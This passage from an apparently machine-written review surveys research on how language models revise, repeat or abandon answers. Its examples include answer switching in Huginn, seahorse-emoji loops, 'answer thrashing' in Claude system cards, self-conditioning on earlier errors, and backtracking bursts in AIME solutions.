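| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
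|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 711 | 33 |
| First answer wrong | 115 | 1,445 |

The models corrected 7% of their wrong first answers and made 4% of their right ones wrong, for a net gain of 3.6 points. The gain was about as small as in the maths problems, but a shortage of errors to correct cannot explain it here, because two thirds of the first answers were wrong. The models differed widely. Qwen 3.8 Max corrected 23 of its 101 wrong answers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected 8 of 258.

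Guo and colleagues also looked for improvements that a model made and then abandoned. They scored each stage of the reasoning on whether the favoured answer was right, how much of the relevant evidence the model had used, and how well the answer fitted that evidence. Models failed to keep between 8% and 60% of the improvements they found. Doubao 2.1 Pro dropped 653 out of 1,084, or 60%. In 33% to 67% of the attempts where models pointed out that a clue conflicted with their answer, they made no effective revision afterwards.

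The earlier reasoning may be one reason a model keeps its answer. To test this, the researchers took attempts in which two Qwen models had identified a conflict while favouring a wrong answer. They had each model continue from either its earlier reasoning or only the puzzle and a short statement of the evidence and the conflict.

| | Kept the wrong answer | Reached the right answer |
|---|---|---|
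| Qwen 3.7 Plus, with earlier reasoning (60 cases) | 56.7% | 10.0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus, without it | 25.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, with earlier reasoning (44 cases) | 47.7% | 11.4% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max, without it | 9.1% | 15.9% |

Removing the earlier reasoning made the models give up wrong answers much more often, but they usually replaced them with other wrong answers. The first model got five more cases right, and the second got two more. Removing the reasoning also caused more errors in a separate group of cases where the favoured answer had been right.

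The benchmark may understate what some models can do when they reason at length, because the researchers turned off extended reasoning for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and MiniMax M3 and analysed a short explanation in each answer instead. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote an average of about 105 characters per puzzle, compared with more than 19,000 for Kimi K3. Language models also did most of the labelling, with targeted checks. In a sample of 50 attempts, two of them agreed 90% of the time on whether a substantial revision had occurred, but they agreed less on the individual revisions.

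### Changing an answer without words

A model can also switch answers without writing anything. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its hidden state through the same group of layers repeatedly before it produces a token. It was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read off the answer it would give.

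Cui and Ye gave Huginn 260 multiple-choice questions and tracked the probabilities of the four options over 30 passes. When asked what kind of animal a starfish is, the model first spread probability across the options, then favoured "fish", and finally switched to "echinoderm". They counted a switch when one option led for at least three passes in a row, then another option did the same and became the final answer.

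The model switched answers in 32% of cases and ended on the right answer in 52% of those. It was 34% more accurate in those cases than in the rest, so its accuracy in the rest was probably about 39%. If the 34% meant percentage points, that accuracy would be 18%, which is worse than guessing. A learned habit of writing "wait" cannot explain these switches, because the model writes nothing between passes. The switches need not involve detecting an error either, since an option with an obvious link to the question may gain probability faster than the right one.

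Accuracy was higher in the cases with a switch, but those cases may differ in other ways from the cases without one, so the comparison doesn't show that switching helped. This selection problem could make switching look better than it is, because the cases without a switch include those in which the model settled on a tempting wrong option and kept it, and those in which no option led for long.

The figures for abandoned answers may also omit the harm that switching can do. Cui and Ye report that the model switched away from the wrong option most similar to the question in 72% of cases, from the second most similar in 22%, and from the least similar in 6%. These add up to 100%, so they include no cases where the model abandoned the right answer. Either that never happened or the researchers left such cases out. Huginn can answer after any pass, so comparing its accuracy just before and just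 after every switch would directly measure both the repairs and the harm.

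## Corrections that repeat without succeeding

A model can point out a mistake it has just made and then make it again, several times in one answer. In a well-known example from 2025, people found that asking a chatbot for the seahorse emoji could set off a long run of wrong emojis, each followed by a correction. Unicode, the standard that defines emojis, has no seahorse. In one answer, the open model gpt-oss-20b suggested a dolphin, wrote "No, that's a dolphin", and then suggested the dolphin again.

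### An emoji that doesn't exist

Science Surf's *Is there a seahorse emoji?* (2025) quotes Brian Huang's explanation of why models write the wrong emoji. To write a token, a model has to produce a final hidden state similar to that token's output vector. For an emoji, this vector is roughly the sum of a part for the subject and a part for "emoji". A model about to write a seahorse emoji therefore builds a state that combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The output layer scores each token by taking the dot product of this state and the token's vector. No token matches the state, so the highest score goes to a near neighbour, such as a fish emoji.

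A toy version has three components, for "sea animal", "horse" and "emoji". Suppose the hidden state is (1, 0.8, 1).

| Candidate | Output vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Fish emoji | (1, 0, 1) | 2.0 |
| Horse emoji | (0, 1, 1) | 1.8 |
| The word "seahorse" | (1, 1, 0) | 1.8 |
| A seahorse emoji, if there were one | (1, 1, 1) | 2.8 |

Softmax divides all the probability among the tokens that exist, so the output layer has no way to leave the space blank. (Real emojis often take several tokens, in which case the substitution happens partway through.)

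The fish then enters the context as an ordinary token. While generating later tokens, the model can compare it with the request and easily find the mismatch. But if the model tries again, its hidden state again combines "seahorse" and "emoji". The main difference is that the context now contains the rejected fish, which may shift the choice to a horse or a shell. The model still can't produce a seahorse emoji, because there isn't one.

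Better error detection would make this worse. In Zhao and colleagues' formula for repeated attempts, rejecting wrong answers raises accuracy only if some attempts are right, and here none can be because the emoji doesn't exist. A model that rejects 90% of its wrong emojis would write ten on average before it stopped, and one that rejects them all would never stop. To end the loop, the model has to take back its claim that the emoji exists, which it can do in ordinary words.

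The AI researcher Theia Vogel analysed these loops with the logit lens in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?*. The measurements cover only the first step of the explanation, the combined state. They can't show why a model treats the seahorse emoji as real. Vogel offers two guesses about that in a passage quoted in the blog post *llms and the seahorse emoji*. Models may have learned the belief from the writing of the many people who share it, or they may have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode. The end of the loop, in which the model rejects the emoji it wrote and returns to much the same state, is also an inference. Testing this would require comparing the hidden states before the first attempt with those before later ones, and changing them to see whether the loop breaks.

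In Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji*, a writer named van der Meulen explains the corrections differently. Once the model has produced a tropical fish, a phrase like "actually, correction" becomes the most probable continuation, according to van der Meulen, because statements followed by corrections are common in the training data. This is the style explanation applied to a single case. If style alone caused the corrections, a model asked for a fish emoji should also give the right one and then retract it. Models don't usually do this, so the mismatch between the emoji requested and the one produced probably matters, although the form of the correction may well be learned.

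### Answer thrashing

In the seahorse case, no correct emoji is available. A model can also get stuck after working out the right answer and writing it down. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 uses the term *answer thrashing* for cases during training where the model switches back and forth between two answers. In its main example, the model is finding the area of a triangle and reaches −½S = −12, which gives S = 24, but it keeps stating the answer as 48. It writes "I keep writing 48 by accident" and later "I JUST TYPED 48 AGAIN". At the end, it derives 24 again and then gives the area as 48.

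Anthropic often saw this on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. On the triangle problem, training had mistakenly rewarded 48 more than 24. The model therefore seems to have had both a calculation that gave 24 and a memorised answer of 48. The calculation determined the number it wrote after an equation, but the memorised answer usually determined the number it wrote after "the answer is".

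A single sampled answer that happened to match the answer key could start such a habit. Anthropic doesn't describe the algorithm behind this case, but under GRPO, if one of 16 answers ended in 48 and was the only one graded as right, its advantage would be 3.87, while each of the others would get −0.26. Training would then strongly reinforce every token in that answer. If its reasoning had correctly arrived at 24, the model would be learning to calculate 24 and then answer 48.

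Anthropic used two tools to look for the memorised answer. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how internal features contribute to an output, traced the 48 back to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model was reading the problem. An *activation oracle*, a model that describes hidden states in words, produced the phrase "the standard answer is 48" from a token in the problem statement. Both results fit the memorisation explanation, since the model already represented 48 as an answer before it had calculated anything. However, they come from one transcript, and Anthropic does not report removing the feature to see whether the model would then answer 24.

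A sparse autoencoder latent related to self-deprecating admissions of error, mostly about misspeaking or mistyping, was active in many of the thrashing transcripts. Its activity may reflect the apologetic text as much as cause it. A latent for panic and anxiety was also active, but it isn't specific to thrashing, because it was active in many long stretches of reasoning with no sign of distress.

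*Answer Thrashing*, an online digest of the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, describes two more cases. In one, the model repeatedly writes "81.0 mW" although it has worked out that the answer is 405 or 810 mW. In the other, it tries to write the variable name "UseDefaultIfEmpty" but keeps producing "UseFieldNameByDefault". Both names begin with "Use", so one wrong choice after that word can lead to the rest of the familiar name. The digest gives no cause for either case. A wrong answer key is a less obvious explanation for the variable name than for the area of a triangle.

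According to the digest, the behaviour occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's transcripts. That is roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6, which implies a rate of about 0.03% for the older model. Anthropic did not see distressed thrashing when people used Opus 4.6 for ordinary work in a pilot, and expected it to be rare outside training.

Mythos Preview usually recovered eventually, but it occasionally submitted an empty answer. *Answer Thrashing* also reports readings from probes for emotion concepts, averaged over 40 examples. Readings for "stubborn" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it was stuck, and fell when it recovered. The early rise suggests that the hidden states change with the first mistake, not only after the model has written a lot of exasperated text. But an average over 40 examples doesn't show that this change causes the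 corrections.

### Knowing that an answer is wrong and being able to replace it

The triangle problem shows that detecting an error, finding a better answer, and giving that answer are separate abilities. The model repeatedly rejected 48 and kept deriving 24, but it could not reliably give 24 as its final answer. With the seahorse emoji, the model also detects its error, but it has no better emoji to offer.

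Another transcript in Anthropic's system card shows a model that detects a failure and has no better answer yet. Opus 4.6 is trying to evaluate an integral I, and its substitutions lead to

I = π²/3 − 4(π²/12 − I/4) = π²/3 − π²/3 + I = I

The equation is true but gives no value for I. The model writes "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!", so it has recognised that the method failed, evidently not for the first time. Nothing here biases it toward a particular wrong answer. It needs a method that doesn't lead back to the same equation, and a stronger error signal would not supply one.

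These differences help explain why a good error detector may be a poor guide to whether a correction will work. In Gemma, the hidden state after an answer predicted the model's verdict far better than it predicted whether a changed answer would be right. The thrashing cases also resemble Llama-3.3-70B's restarts under steering, which succeeded far less often while the steering vector was active. A memorised answer may act like a steering vector that is always active, pushing each new attempt in the same direction as the last.

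Adding "wait" can help when a model would otherwise not check its work. But in the triangle transcript, the model had already checked its work many times, and correcting the answer key before training would have been more useful.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

Failed attempts stay in the context, where they may make the next attempt worse. Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this in multi-turn conversations. They gave models a dictionary that matched five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn, the user supplied a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of the initial group, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its attempts.

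Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of a model's earlier mistakes on its accuracy from the effect of a longer conversation. They replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, any decline had to come from length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call *self-conditioning*.

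Errors in the history made the model worse at steps it could otherwise do. This effect goes beyond carrying over a wrong total, because the researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong.

The larger models Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, so they had largely overcome the problem of length. Their accuracy still fell as the researchers added errors to the history. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from the same ability that lets models learn from examples in a prompt. A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to follow a record of mistakes with another mistake, and a larger model may be better at picking up that pattern.

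Even a moderate effect of this kind can add up. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate when its history contains no errors, and the rate rises by half the share of errors in its history. The error rate e then settles where e = 0.01 + 0.5e, which is 2%. If it rises by nine tenths of that share instead, it settles at 10%.

Qwen3 models in thinking mode did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the right result more than the most likely continuation. Another is that the software removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model could work on each turn afresh, and its reasoning didn't refer back to its earlier answers. Removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning in models without thinking, which gives the second reason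 some independent support. Neither asking those models to verify their answers nor prompting them to reason step by step fully solved the problem.

A reasoning model may still be vulnerable to errors in its own reasoning, since the errors in these tests were in short answers from earlier turns, which the model could ignore. In answer thrashing, the wrong number is in the text the model is still writing, and each extra 48 could make the next one more likely. Neither Anthropic's transcripts nor the running totals test this.

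*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) studied a case where the model doesn't reject the error. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a series of records and numbered each one. Without interference, it made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then edited the conversation history, raising the number in one of the model's answers, from step 100 or soon after, by 10. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong number 16 to 20 steps later, although the jump was visible in the text. By Sinha and colleagues' measure, each of those later steps would count as correct, because the model added one every time.

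All 20 runs returned to the right count within two steps when a reminder of the last valid number came before each later message. The model could produce the right number once it had the right starting point. Because Serval repeated the reminder every time, the experiment doesn't show that one reminder would have been enough.

The model's own mistakes also persisted. When Serval placed irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, and about 63% of all its lines had a wrong number. Counting is simple enough to continue without checking the earlier number, so this result may not extend to steps that involve more calculation.

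### Early backtracking and late clusters

Endless loops are extreme cases, but repeated backtracking is common in long solutions to hard problems. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) examined 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B, 100 for each of 60 AIME problems. They treated each line of reasoning as a step and had the same model, with thinking turned off, score its confidence that the step was a backtrack. If two backtracks began within 500 words of each other, they belonged to the same *burst*.

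The table counts a step as a backtrack if it scores at least 50 out of 100, which is a fairly strict threshold. Where the table gives a range, one end comes from a threshold of 60. Only bursts with at least two backtracks count.

| | AIME 2024, right | AIME 2024, wrong | AIME 2025, right | AIME 2025, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median length in words | 5,752 | 14,898 | 6,385 | 14,627 |
| Solutions with any backtrack | 77–80% | 98–99% | 81–84% | 98–99% |
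| Median position of the first backtrack | about 2,500 words | about 3,500 words | about 2,100 words | about 3,500 words |
| Average number of bursts | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| Chance that a step in the last twentieth is a backtrack | 1.6–1.7% | 9.5–9.9% | 1.0–1.2% | 5.0–5.3% |

Most correct solutions contain at least one backtrack, so backtracking alone is not a sign of failure. Wrong solutions contain about three times as many bursts as correct ones, but they are also more than twice as long. The average number of bursts divided by the median length is about 0.2 per 1,000 words in correct solutions and between 0.2 and 0.3 in wrong ones, so most of the difference in the number of bursts reflects length.

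Length also affects the finding that successful solutions backtrack earlier. Their first backtrack comes sooner in absolute terms but later relative to the typical length of a solution, at about 43% of the way through correct solutions on AIME 2024 and 23% of the way through incorrect ones.

In the final twentieth of solutions, a step in a wrong solution is about five or six times as likely to be a backtrack as a step in a correct one. This contrast is harder to attribute to length, because the last row gives a rate per step. It fits a model that keeps rejecting its attempts without finding a better one, but it may be due as much to the successful solutions, which often end with the model writing up an answer it has already settled on. The comparison also pools easy and hard problems, so the selection problem applies.

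Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also found more bursts in wrong solutions in 11 other combinations of model and problem set. The gap was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, where solutions are shorter. Qwen3-8B, for example, averaged 0.66 bursts in right solutions there and 0.89 in wrong ones. Each model labelled its own reasoning, with no human labels to check against, and the models used the scoring scale very differently.

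The researchers also tried to use bursts to stop failing solutions early. They trained a rule to discard solutions that seemed likely to fail, based on the backtracking up to a set number of words. On AIME 2024, 73.2% of all solutions were correct. At 2,000 words, the rule discarded 21.7% of them, and 73.5% of the rest were correct, about the same as discarding solutions at random. At 5,000 words, it discarded 64.6%, and only 68.2% of the rest were correct.

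The paper compares these results with keeping only the solutions that finish within the same number of words, which gives 10.0% accuracy at 2,000 words and 45.7% at 5,000. The rule does better than this harsh limit, but no better than keeping every solution. It did become informative at 12,000 words, where 79.4% of the solutions it kept were right, but keeping only the solutions that had finished by then worked slightly better, at 80.6%, while discarding a similar share.
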